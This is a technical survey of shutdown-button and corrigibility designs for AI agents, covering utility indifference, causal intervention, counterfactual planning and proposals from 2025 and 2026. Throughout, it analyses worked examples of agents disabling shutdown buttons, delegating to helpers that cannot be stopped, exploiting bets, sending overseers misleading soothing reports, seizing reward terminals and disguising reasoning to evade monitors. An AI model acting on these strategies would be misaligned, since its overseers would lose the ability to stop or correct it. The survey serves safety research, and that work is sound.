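The investor conditions on its own act, which doesn't affect the scandal. The agent with the lottery device conditions on the press, which its act does affect, so giving that agent a causal rule for its acts wouldn't remove the problem.

### Events that the agent cannot affect

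The lottery device needs a button that the agent can press. Suppose instead that a random timer, which the agent can't alter or predict, presses the button with probability 0.2. A lottery ticket is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 whether or not the agent conditions on the button not being pressed, because the timer's action carries no information about the ticket.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this use of conditioning *effective disbelief*. It makes an agent behave as if an event Z could never happen, without giving it any false beliefs. They require Z to be *unriggable*, which means that after any sequence of observations and acts, the probability of Z is the same whatever the agent plans to do next. The designers then give the agent a constant reward c if Z happens and leave its ordinary reward R unchanged otherwise. The value of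 a plan π is:

P(Z) c + P(not Z) E[R | not Z; π]

Neither P(Z) nor c depends on the plan, so the agent ranks its plans by E[R | not Z; π], as it would if it were certain that Z wouldn't happen. The designers don't need to add a compensatory reward. If the plan could change P(Z), the agent would also have a reason to make Z more or less likely, which could change the ranking.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people it takes for adults and later serves alcohol. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification itself. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance correctly shows whether a visitor is an adult two-thirds of the time. Human staff check 1 per cent of visitors at random, correct any wrong wristband decisions and penalise the robot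 by 1 for each.

The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, because this lets it serve more drinks. Its reward then averages 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance. So the designers set its reward to zero for every visitor the staff don't check, which makes it act as if they check everyone. Giving a wristband is now worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if the visitor looks adult and −1/3 if the visitor looks too young, while refusing one is worth 0 in both cases. The robot therefore goes by appearance, although the staff still check only one visitor in a hundred.

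The post *Utility vs Probability* generalises the method. If the agent can't affect an event X, doubling its utilities in worlds where X happens has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of X. Suppose the odds of X are even, and one act is better than another by 3 if X happens and worse by 4 if it doesn't. The first act is worse by 0.5 on average. Doubling the utilities where X happens makes it better by 1, while doubling the odds makes it better by about 0.67. These advantages differ in size, but by the same positive factor for every pair of acts, so the agent's choices are the same. Effective disbelief is the limiting case where the multiplier is zero for worlds with the unwanted event.

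The equivalence fails if the agent can affect X. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but adding 100 only where X happens gives it a reason to bring X about. *Utility vs Probability* also points out that an agent may be indifferent to X at first and stop being indifferent before X happens. In its example, the agent starts to care about a coin toss when someone it dislikes bets on the result. To prevent this, the designers have to make the agent indifferent to X given every event that could happen before X.

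An agent can bet on an event even if it can't affect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that receives a fixed reward if a coin lands heads, whatever else happens. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet on heads doesn't reduce its reward. The method is therefore safest where nobody can offer the agent such bets, or where losing them wouldn't matter to anyone.

### A shutdown signal that can fail

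Armstrong's 2010 design makes the agent indifferent to the outcome of a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, where one outcome will very probably set off the explosives. He prefers a quantum event because its probability stays constant and because the agent can't discover in advance that one outcome is impossible. Such a discovery might leave the agent dividing zero by zero when it calculates the payment. He also sets the payment separately for each history of the world up to the event. With the lottery device, a losing ticket is already part of that history, so the agent can't calculate the payment as if the ticket had won.

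Fallenstein models this design with a signal that travels from the button to the agent and very occasionally fails. Let x = 1 if the signal would get through and x = 0 if it would fail. The agent's act has no influence on x, and x is independent of everything else. The agent switches to v only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through:

U = u, if s = 0 or x = 0

U = v − E[v | s = 1, x = 1; a] + E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a], if s = 1 and x = 1

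There are again three steps:

1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[u | s = 0; a].
2. If somebody presses it and the signal fails, the agent expects E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a].
3. If somebody presses it and the signal gets through, the v terms cancel, and the agent again expects E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a].

Weighting these by their probabilities gives:

E[U; a] = P(s = 0; a) E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a]

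This is the expected value of u under a different probability distribution, q:

q(w; a) = P(s = 0; a) P(w | s = 0; a) + P(s = 1; a) P(w | s = 1, x = 0; a)

The distribution moves all the probability of "pressed, signal gets through" to "pressed, signal fails" and leaves worlds without a press alone, so the probability of a press doesn't change. The agent acts as if people may press the button but the signal always fails when they do.

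Suppose the agent keeps earning its usual u when the signal fails. Of the four acts, working is then worth 10 and disabling the button 9. The lottery device is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, because the agent no longer ignores the worlds in which the ticket loses. Delegating is worth 11, since the helper does the same work whether or not someone has pressed the button.

| Act | u or v as the button dictates | Conditioning on no press | Rare signal failure |
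|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Build the lottery device | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4.8 | 11 | 11 |
| Best act | disable the button | build the device | delegate |

Fallenstein could see no way to rebuild the lottery device here but wasn't sure that it was impossible. It is impossible if x really is independent of everything else, because conditioning on x = 0 then affects only the probability of the signal, and q gives everything else, including the ticket, its true probability. The device can work only if the agent can influence x. The agent could then make sure that someone presses the button and arrange for the signal to fail only if the ticket wins, so the device would again be worth 100.

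### A bet on the signal

Under q, the agent still acts on a probability for signal failure that is very different from its credence. Suppose the signal fails once in a million times. The agent makes sure someone will press the button and offers a businessperson a bet. The agent will pay everything it has, say 10 units, if the signal gets through, and receive 100 units if the signal fails. The businessperson accepts because they are almost certain to win.

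The agent's true expected loss is almost 10 units. But under q, the signal fails whenever someone presses the button, so working and making the bet is worth 10 + 100 = 110, far more than any of the four acts. If the signal gets through, as is likely, the agent loses its assets, and the payment compensates it as if it had won the bet. As with the lottery device, this compensation counts only in the agent's objective.

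The bet also makes the agent care whether the button is pressed. Without a press, the signal has its true chance of failing under q, and working with the bet is worth almost nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to cause the press. It still meets Armstrong's requirement of indifference to the chance event, but the designers also wanted it to leave the button alone.

Fallenstein also considered a variant in which the payment conditions on whether s and x are equal. Since x can always take either value, neither case can have probability zero. The published formula gives the agent u when s = x, and otherwise v − E[v | s = x; a] + E[u | s ≠ x; a]. This formula can't be right, because the payment is made in worlds where s ≠ x but subtracts the expected value of v in worlds where s = x, so the terms don't cancel.

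The simplest correction is to exchange the two cases and leave the payment as it is:

U = u, if s ≠ x

U = v − E[v | s = x; a] + E[u | s ≠ x; a], if s = x

The v terms now cancel and E[U; a] = E[u | s ≠ x; a]. The agent shuts down, as it should, if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. It also shuts down in the rare case when nobody presses the button and x = 0. Fallenstein's comment that the agent acts as if it had conditioned on s = x needs the same correction. Exchanging the conditions inside the payment would also make the terms cancel. But unless x = 1 were redefined to mean that the signal failed, the agent would then keep working after nearly every press and shut down when nobody had pressed the button.

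Fallenstein rejects this variant because the agent would still make the losing bet. The corrected formula also brings back the problem with the lottery device. With a failure rate of one in a million, "ticket wins, no press, x = 1" has a probability of about 0.01, and "ticket loses, press, x = 0" about 0.000001. These are the only two cases where s ≠ x, so conditioning on s ≠ x makes a win almost certain, and the device is worth about 99.99. The earlier version avoided this by conditioning separately on the worlds with a press, whereas this one pools them with the worlds without a press.

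### The helper that ignores shutdown

The agent still delegates in the version with the rare failure, because the payment offsets the harm that the helper does after a press. For delegating, v is −20 after a press, so conditioning on no press gives a payment of 11 − (−20) = 31. If the helper did a thousand times as much damage, v would be −20,000, the payment would be 20,011, and delegating would still be worth 11. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any amount of u, however small, to prevent any loss of v, however large.

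They illustrate the problem with an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent won't make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button if doing so takes any extra effort. The *Guide* has an agent that coordinates drones. Even if its designers gave it a much lower v for letting the drones fall out of the sky than for landing them first, it wouldn't give up any u beforehand to make a safe landing possible.

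Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. But in Fallenstein's model of it, v cancels just as completely, and delegating beats working by 11 to 10. Soares and colleagues also doubt that a better choice of compensating term would help, because an agent that behaves exactly as a u-maximiser would until someone presses the button won't give up u to preserve its ability to shut down. The designers would have to decide how much u the agent should give up for that ability.

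A suggestion from Armstrong and O'Rourke points to one way of setting this price, although they make it for a different reason. They note that an agent wouldn't expect to gain or lose anything by deleting its compensating payment, so nothing motivates it to keep the payment. To make the payment more stable, they propose subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward. If the designers subtract only a fraction 1 − ε of the expected v, an act is worth:

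E[u | s = 0; a] + ε P(s = 1; a) E[v | s = 1; a]

Delegating is then worth 11 − 4ε, so the agent prefers to work only if ε is above 0.25. If v were −20,000, an ε just above 0.00025 would be enough. But the agent is no longer fully indifferent, because it has a small reason to avoid a press when it expects v to be negative and to cause one when it expects v to be positive. The change also doesn't help with the lottery device, because its v is 0.

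Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference gives an acceptable result if four conditions hold:

- Whenever the agent's first decisions are the best for u given no request, its human overseer will still request shutdown when it would be better.
- After those decisions, the agent can still obey every request it receives.
- Both a request and its absence have some probability whatever the agent does.
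- Shutting down never leaves the overseer worse off than a neutral outcome.

If v also penalises disobedience heavily enough, the agent obeys every request it receives, though it might not have obeyed one that had no chance of arising. Delegating violates the second condition, because no later decision can make the helper stop, and disabling the button violates the third. The theorem therefore applies only where the designers have already ruled out acts like these. Given the same four acts, an agent that intervened on the press and gave equal weight to the cases with and without one would choose to work.

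## Agents made indifferent by intervening on the event

The compensating payment removes an agent's reason to disable its shutdown button, but it also leads the agent to build the lottery device or to delegate to a helper that nobody can stop. *Causal indifference* avoids both results by supposing the press in a different way. The agent evaluates each act under two interventions, one that keeps the button unpressed and one that presses it, and combines the results with fixed weights:

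V(a) = (1 − w) E[u | do(s = 0); a] + w E[v | do(s = 1); a]

As before, s = 1 means a press, u is the agent's ordinary utility function, and v rewards a safe shutdown. The weight w is the same for every act, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Jessica Taylor, who wrote about it in 2016. They weight the two terms equally, which is enough to show how the rule works, though designers could choose other weights.

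### Four rules and four choices

For the four acts, the two interventions give these values:

| Act | u if an intervention prevents a press | v if an intervention causes a press | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Build the lottery device | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delegate | 11 | −20 | −4.5 |

The agent works. Each of the four rules now recommends a different act:

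| Act | u or v as the button dictates | Conditioning on no press | Rare signal failure | Intervening on the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Build the lottery device | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delegate | 4.8 | 11 | 11 | −4.5 |
| Best act | disable the button | build the device | delegate | work |

An agent that follows u or v depending on whether the button is pressed doesn't move any probability, so it gains by lowering the true chance of a press.

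With the lottery device, conditioning on no press moves a probability of 0.99 to the world where the ticket wins. Intervening to prevent the press instead moves that 0.99 from "ticket loses, button pressed" to "ticket loses, button unpressed", because pressing the button does not affect the ticket. The probability of winning the prize stays at 0.01, and the device is worth 1 in that half of the calculation.

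Under the design with the rare signal failure, the agent also leaves the ticket alone, but v cancels out, so the helper's behaviour after a press doesn't lower the agent's utility. Under causal indifference, the agent evaluates every act a second time with the button pressed, and in that evaluation the helper lowers its utility by 20.

Disabling the button doesn't let the agent avoid this second evaluation. The intervention replaces the mechanism that normally moves the button, so it shifts all the probability to worlds where the button goes down even though the agent has disabled it. The agent therefore loses 1 unit of u by disabling the button and gains nothing.

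Equal weights also set the rate at which the agent trades u for v, which the payment left out. The agent will give up one unit of u to gain one unit of v, so it prefers working to delegating whenever the helper's harm after a press is greater than 1. The agent on the construction site would make the machines stop safely if doing so lowered u by less than it raised v.

But the agent leaves the button connected only because disconnecting it takes effort. If the button contained parts that would raise u to 10.5, dismantling it would be worth 5.25, so the agent would do it. Causal indifference removes the agent's motive to disable the button but doesn't give it a motive to protect the button.

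### What the agent needs besides obedience

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: if a person requested shutdown, the agent and all its helpers would shut down, even if the request had no chance of arising by itself.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than shutting it down.
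- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral outcome.

The caution requirement rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three requirements leaves the person no worse off, on average, than the neutral outcome would.

Causal indifference produces such an agent if some obedient policy exists and if, whenever the penalty for disobedience is large enough, the policies that score best under the causal objective ensure vigilance and caution. The proof sets the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain from u. Since the agent evaluates every policy with a request in place, any policy that might disobey the request then scores worse than one that obeys it.

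These conditions are weaker than those for the payment, which works only if every act that looks best without a request leaves the agent able to obey one. Causal indifference requires only that one obedient policy exist, because the agent has a reason to look for it. The interventions also cover both the case with a request and the case without one, even if one of these would otherwise have no chance of arising.

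Carey and Everitt's diagram understates this difference. It shows both kinds of agent treating the request as something their first decision can't influence. The only difference it shows is that one kind assumes no request will come, while the other allows for both cases. On that reading, an agent with the payment would value the lottery device at 1 instead of 100.

The theorem also assumes vigilance and caution and derives only obedience, so it is weaker than it may appear. Carey and Everitt give an example where vigilance fails. A person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. They request shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes want shutdown and fail to ask. Manipulation also brings the agent a little extra reward.

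Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever request arrives. A person who wanted shutdown and failed to ask gets a utility of −4, and the average over all cases is −1/4. The person would have done at least as well by shutting the agent down at the start.

Suppose the agent has a fifth act available, which is to work while sending its overseers reassuring reports. This raises u to 10.2 because the overseers approve its equipment requests more quickly. The reports also stop the overseers from noticing when they should press the button. This act is worth 5.1, so the agent prefers it to ordinary work. The agent gains nothing from the missed presses, but it has no reason to avoid them either.

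Carey and Everitt propose choosing the best policy that satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution. This works by definition if such a policy exists. But vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, and designers who could specify it would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### A die that imitates the intervention

Designers can give the same objective to an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility and has no concept of intervention. They install a hidden three-sided die that almost always lands blank. With a small probability ε it lands on "block", and a mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. With the same probability it lands on "press", and a mechanism pushes the button down. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is:

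U = (1 − w)u, if the die lands on "block"

U = wv, if the die lands on "press"

U = 0, if the die lands blank

The expected value of an act is then ε times V(a). If ε is one in a million, working is worth 5 millionths and disabling the button is worth 4.5 millionths. Every value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

If the agent sees that the button is down, it knows that the die landed either blank or on "press". Only "press" affects its utility, so it maximises v and shuts down. If the button is up, it maximises u for the corresponding reason. Before it knows which will happen, it has a reason to gather resources and postpone important decisions.

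As the weight w approaches zero, v stops counting and the objective becomes a variant of utility indifference. Among the four acts, delegating ranks above working once w falls below 1/21. The agent must also have no access to the mechanisms, because if it could read the die, it could choose to behave well only when the die wasn't blank.

An agent with this objective makes bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button with probability 0.2, and it normally goes down exactly when they try. Someone offers the agent a bet that pays 10 if people try to press the button and it stays up, and loses 1 otherwise. When the die lands on "block", the button stays up whether or not people try, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If money doesn't affect v, accepting adds 0.6 to the value of any act, so the agent accepts, even though it will win only about once in five million times.

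The bet also gives the agent a reason to interfere. If it could alarm people so much that they were certain to try to press the button, the bet would add 5 instead of 0.6. They would nearly always succeed, and the agent would shut down and lose the bet. The agent is still indifferent to whether the button goes down, but it now cares whether people want to press it.

Another problem arises if people have a backup, so that when they press the button and it fails, they attack the agent by other means and reduce u to 0. When the die lands on "block", this happens with probability 0.2, so working earns an average u of 8 and has a value of 4. If the agent could prevent the attack by giving up 1 unit of u, perhaps through psychological manipulation, u would be 9 and the value 4.5. The agent would therefore take away people's backup, even though the button almost never fails.

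Conditioning on no press avoids this problem. If the button is reliable and nobody has pressed it, nobody has tried to, so there is no attack to prevent. Working is worth 10 and preventing the attack only 9. The design with the rare signal failure has the problem because it includes worlds where people press the button and watch the agent carry on. In that design, working is worth 8 and preventing the attack 9. The causally indifferent agent does not treat an unpressed button as evidence. This stops it from exploiting the lottery device, but also makes it prepare for a conflict that is very unlikely to happen.

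Designers could tell people not to use other means if the button fails. But the agent would have to believe that people would comply, and the instruction would remove a safeguard if the button really did break.

### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the intervention into the model the agent uses for planning. The agent learns from real observations how its acts affect its surroundings. It then uses what it has learned to construct a *planning world*, in which its designers have removed or redirected some causal links. It finds the best policy for the planning world and, in the real world, performs the act that this policy specifies.

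In Holtman's design for a stop button, a press switches the real agent into a mode where it does nothing. But the agent plans in a model world where it carries on as before after a press, so it has no direct reason to stop people from pressing the button. The design cuts the link between the press and the agent's response, whereas causal indifference cuts the links that lead to the press.

With u as its reward function, this agent would value the four acts at 10, 9, 1 and 11, the same as under the rare signal failure, and would delegate. Holtman acknowledges that a helper built to maximise reward in the planning world is unlikely to include the stop button, and describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved. The design also stops the agent after a fixed time, or when the utility it expects in the planning world exceeds a set limit. The utility limit might stop the agent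 before it finished building a very powerful helper, but not before it finished a modest one.

Another design lets people correct the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000. An agent that plans with an accurate model of the terminal will type in the new function. It would fight people for control of the terminal even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

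Holtman redirects the links in the planning world so that the current reward function determines all future rewards, whatever anyone types. The agent then gains no reward from what is typed, so it makes paperclips. When people enter a new function in the real world, the agent constructs a new planning world around it. Holtman reports that an earlier agent with a compensating term in its reward function behaves identically. So a compensating term can produce the same behaviour as an intervention if the designers calculate it correctly.

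Holtman gives an exact definition of indifference in terms of intervention. An agent is indifferent to a variable in its planning world if replacing the variable's mechanism with any other would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. This holds for any variable that the agent's decisions influence but that isn't on a causal path from those decisions to its utility.

The definition covers the signal from the terminal but not the terminal itself, which the agent might dismantle for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and supplying scrap near the factory, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get metal. The agent could also have an indirect reason to control the stop button. If it planned to threaten people into making paperclips, its threats would work better once it had blocked their access to the button.

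People in the planning world may attack the agent too. Holtman describes earlier simulations in which they attacked because their input terminal didn't work, much like the people who turn to other means when the die blocks the button. Designers could give the people in the planning world stronger weapons or allies to make the agent less willing to start a fight, but Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous in the real world. Designers could instead leave some of the weapons people really have out of the planning world, so that the agent doesn't plan for them.

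### A coin that reveals the press

Intervening on the press also makes the agent ignore useful warnings. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Every other outcome is worth 0.

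| Plan | Actual average | Value when the agent intervenes on the press |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent always makes a paperclip, although following the coin would earn 1 more on average. The intervention replaces the mechanism that connects the coin to the button, so heads no longer indicates a press. The agent rates the best and worst plans equally.

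A causally indifferent agent doesn't take signs that its button will be pressed as a reason to expect a press, and we can regard this as a defect. Operators may reach for the button several steps before they press it, or they may be likely to press it after lightning has damaged the agent. Designers would want the agent to recognise these signs and start shutting down safely, without trying to influence the press.

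The agent's behaviour can also be seen as what its designers asked for. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Chris Olah describe the general aim as choosing acts for their effect on one quantity while ignoring any effect that passes through another. For example, an agent might maximise its reward while ignoring its influence on the program that calculates the reward. The coin matters only because of its effect on the button, so an agent that ignores the button should also ignore the coin.

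The second reading describes the rule correctly, but it doesn't make the result desirable. The aim was to ignore the agent's own influence through the button, and the agent has no influence on the coin. Ordinary expected utility already gives the right plan here, and it gives the agent no reason to interfere, because none of the agent's acts changes the chance of a press. The intervention therefore only makes the plan worse in this case.

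Signs that the agent can influence are harder to handle. If the weight on a press depended on the coin, rising to 1 on heads and falling to 0 on tails, the agent would choose the best plan. But if the weight depended on the operators' movements, the agent might gain by changing how they moved. Conditioning on no press does not help either. If heads led to a press 99 per cent of the time, an agent with the payment would see heads, assume that nobody would press the button, and make a staple.

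### Choosing the variable and the graph

A chain of variables runs from people's wishes to the agent's shutdown, and the designers must choose which one to set by intervention. *Stop button* proposes intervening on whether people want to press the button. If they want to, the button should go down and the agent should stop; otherwise, the agent should pursue its other goals. When someone is about to press the button, the agent evaluates its other goals by supposing that the person changes their mind, so it has no reason to obstruct them.

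This helps with two of the earlier problems. If an intervention makes people not want to press the button, nobody tries to press it and fails, so there is no attack to prevent. If an intervention makes them want to press it, an agent that has dismantled the button will keep running, and v can penalise this, which gives the agent a reason to keep the button working.

A comment on *Stop button* objects that the agent could disregard wishes that arise in the ordinary way. Suppose people see the agent preparing to kill them and want to shut it down. The agent locks the doors to the button, because its objective concerns wishes that an intervention produces, and theirs have an ordinary cause. The die is less open to this objection because a pressed button can look the same whether a person or a hidden mechanism pressed it. A wish usually comes with visible reasons, so designers would find it harder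 to stop the agent from telling ordinary wishes from those an intervention produced.

The result also depends on which other variables the graph contains. Suppose the designers want an agent to ignore how its reports affect its overseers' level of worry. In all the agent's data, a frank report leaves the overseers worried and distrustful and leads to a u of 10, while a soothing report leaves them calm and trusting and leads to a u of 12. The agent evaluates a soothing report under an intervention that keeps the overseers worried.

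If the extra 2 units come from lower worry in the agent's model, the soothing report is worth 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer it. If they come from higher trust, the report is still worth 12 and the agent sends it. Both models fit the data perfectly, because the agent has never observed overseers who are both worried and trusting. If such overseers are rare rather than absent from the data, the agent's decision may depend on a few unusual people.

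The designers can respond by adding trust to the graph and intervening on that too. The soothing report is then worth 10 under either model. But the agent also stops valuing trust it could earn through good work, and another variable, such as the overseers' mood, may still carry the effect. Holtman notes that designers can always make an agent indifferent by editing its planning world. In the extreme case they can delete its utility, but its behaviour would then have no connection to its goals. They have to remove enough links to suppress the unwanted incentive but leave enough for the agent to be useful.

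### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has the agent suppose that it refuses to be changed. The method covers shutdown and any other update to the agent's goal, and works in three steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse updates, so that it has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
2. Reward each act by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it really refuses them.
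3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that, on its way to a target, must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent detours to disable the requests. If they reward acceptance, it loops back to receive more of them. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It also considers only its immediate reward, received when it selects an act, so it can't gain by protecting its goal for the future.

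The rule resembles imaging. Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal takes the probability of each state where an update has changed the agent's goal and moves it to the state with the same surroundings and the old goal. The agent therefore gains nothing from the lottery device. But the basic method would value our four acts at 10, 9, 1 and 11, plus the same small bonus, so the agent would delegate. Hudson adds an extension to deal with newly created agents. Hudson also warns that disrupting the update channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because the method doesn't discourage disruption that has no downside for the agent. The same warning applies to causal indifference.

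Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in simple simulated grids. Applied through prompts, it also sharply reduced how often language models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

As Hudson describes it, Thornley's 2025 proposal has the agent compare only histories of the same length, so that it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. Hudson objects that such an agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain, even when the chance is very small. An agent that conditions on no press makes a similar mistake about the lottery ticket.

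*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) constrains preferences instead of probabilities. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and every act includes a choice about whether to shut down. The person's preferences about shutdown and their preferences about the other acts must be independent of each other. This condition doesn't specify how the robot should redistribute the probability of a button press, so it is neither conditioning nor intervention.

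*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the corrigibility criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues across a class of problems where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected reward using their actual beliefs, so it doesn't directly apply to a causally indifferent agent, which weighs a press by a fixed number instead of its credence.

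*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether designers should want indifference at all. It requires agents not to try to prevent shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, and it drops the requirement that agents not try to cause such requests. If an agent's work is about to lead to a catastrophe, it may be better if the agent encourages people to shut it down. A causally indifferent agent has no reason to do this, because making the shutdown button more likely to be pressed adds nothing to the value of any act.

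## Where the event's own probability comes from

An agent that has no incentive to influence its shutdown button still needs a weight, w, for the case in which someone presses it. This weight sets how much ordinary utility the agent will give up to prepare for a shutdown. Designers can choose a number in advance, use the probability of a press under some default policy, or use the probability under the agent's own policy, where a *policy* is a rule for what to do after each possible observation.

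### A number chosen in advance

The simplest weight is a constant. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* sets it at one half, so that a press and no press count equally. Nothing the agent does or learns can change this weight, but it may be far from the true probability of a press. Suppose the agent can make preparations that lower u by 1 and would raise v by 5 after a press. With equal weights, they add 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 to the agent's objective. If the true probability of a press is 1 per cent, they result in an average loss of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.94.

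Designers might be happy with that, since they may want the agent to be more prepared for shutdown than the probability of shutdown justifies. The weight then sets how much the agent will give up to be ready, and they shouldn't expect the agent to treat it as a forecast.

### The probability under a default policy

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* gets the weight from a second distribution over the agent's acts. The agent chooses its real act freely but calculates the probability of a press as if its act came from this second distribution, which it can't change.

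If working normally is the default among the four acts discussed earlier, a press has a weight of 0.2. An agent that evaluates outcomes by intervening on the button then values working at 8, disabling the button at 7.2, delegating at 4.8 and the lottery device at 0.8, so it works normally. If disabling the button is the default, a press has zero weight. The harm that the helper does after a press then doesn't affect the agent's evaluation, and the agent delegates.

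A comment on the post objects that the default may have little bearing on real life. If the default is to act at random, people may have no reason to press the button. The agent is then confident that nobody will press it, so it doesn't check. Suppose checking reduces utility by 0.1 and responding correctly to a press adds 20. With a weight of 0.001 on a press, the expected gain from checking is 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the agent never checks, even if its actual behaviour has made a press likely.

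### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a default policy differently, to decide which reward the agent receives. Their example is the concert-venue robot, which gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later. Appearance is right two-thirds of the time, and staff check 1 visitor in 100. If the robot goes by appearance, it loses 1/300 per visitor in penalties and earns 1/2 from drinks. If it gives everyone a wristband, it loses 1/200 and earns 199/200.

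To repair this, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "the visitor has a wristband" with "the visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". The policy of always checking only has to define the event, so it can be a bad one for the robot to follow. It would score −1 on average, because the robot loses 1 for asking for ID and the policy, as the paper defines it, then has the robot serve drinks at random. Under this policy, adults would get wristbands and others wouldn't, so the robot now earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving anyone else. Handing out a wristband can't change that reward, because it doesn't change the visitor's age.

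The first two rows of this table give the robot's expected reward per visitor before and after the repair, assuming it later makes the best decision about drinks. The last row is for a second repair.

| What the drinks reward depends on | Looks adult: give | Looks adult: refuse | Looks young: give | Looks young: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wristband the visitor has | 0.993 | 0 | 0.987 | 0 |
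| The wristband they would have if the robot always checked ID | 0.333 | 0.327 | −0.007 | 0 |
| The visitor's age, counted only if staff check it | 0.0033 | 0 | −0.0033 | 0 |

After the first repair, the robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and refuses the rest. It prefers the right decision by only 0.007, and that margin comes from the staff's penalties and from what the robot learns when they correct it.

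This method needs a suitable default policy, and it takes away people's control. The robot now serves whoever it believes is an adult, whether or not they are wearing a wristband. If staff removed the wristband of an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would have no reason to stop serving him. Similarly, an agent whose reward depended on whether people would have pressed the button under a default policy could ignore a real press.

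### Using the rare checks

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative still depends on the real wristband. The robot earns 1 for serving an adult whom staff have checked and loses 1 for serving a checked visitor who is too young. It scores 0 for serving anyone unchecked.

The robot can't change the probability of either event. When it sees a wristband, it also can't tell whether staff have checked that visitor. If they have, the wristband is correct, so the robot does best to serve people with wristbands and refuse everyone else. The robot expects the same income from drinks whether it gives a wristband or refuses one, since staff correct the wristband in every case that counts towards that income. This income is 2/300 for a visitor who looks adult and 1/300 for one who looks young. Only the penalties differ, and they favour giving wristbands based on appearance.

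The method resembles the hidden die, which replaced the press with rare events outside the agent's control. Both depend on secrecy. If the robot could see which visitors the staff had checked, it would no longer have a reason to refuse drinks to unchecked visitors without wristbands.

### The probability under the agent's own policy

A default can be a poor forecast because the agent doesn't follow it. Taylor and Olah's definition in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* removes the mismatch. Let d be a probability distribution over the agent's acts or policies, and let P_d(b) be the probability that the event takes the value b if the agent draws its choice from d. The value of switching to another distribution d′ is:

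V_d(d′) = Σ_b P_d(b) E[U | do(b); d′]

The agent calculates the event's probability from the distribution d, its current policy, then evaluates an alternative d′ while intervening to set the event. A distribution d is a solution if no d′ has a higher value than d. The probability the agent uses is then correct for the policy it follows, but when it evaluates an alternative, it ignores how that alternative would change the probability.

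Of the four acts, only working is a solution. It leads to a press with probability 0.2, and at a weight of 0.2 it has the highest value. Disabling the button gives a weight of zero, at which delegating has the highest value, and delegating gives a weight of 0.2, at which working does.

In other cases, no single act is a solution. Taylor and Olah describe an agent that can do one of four things:

- Shut down at once.
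- Press the button and then shut down.
- Make ten paperclips, which leads people to press the button.
- Destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

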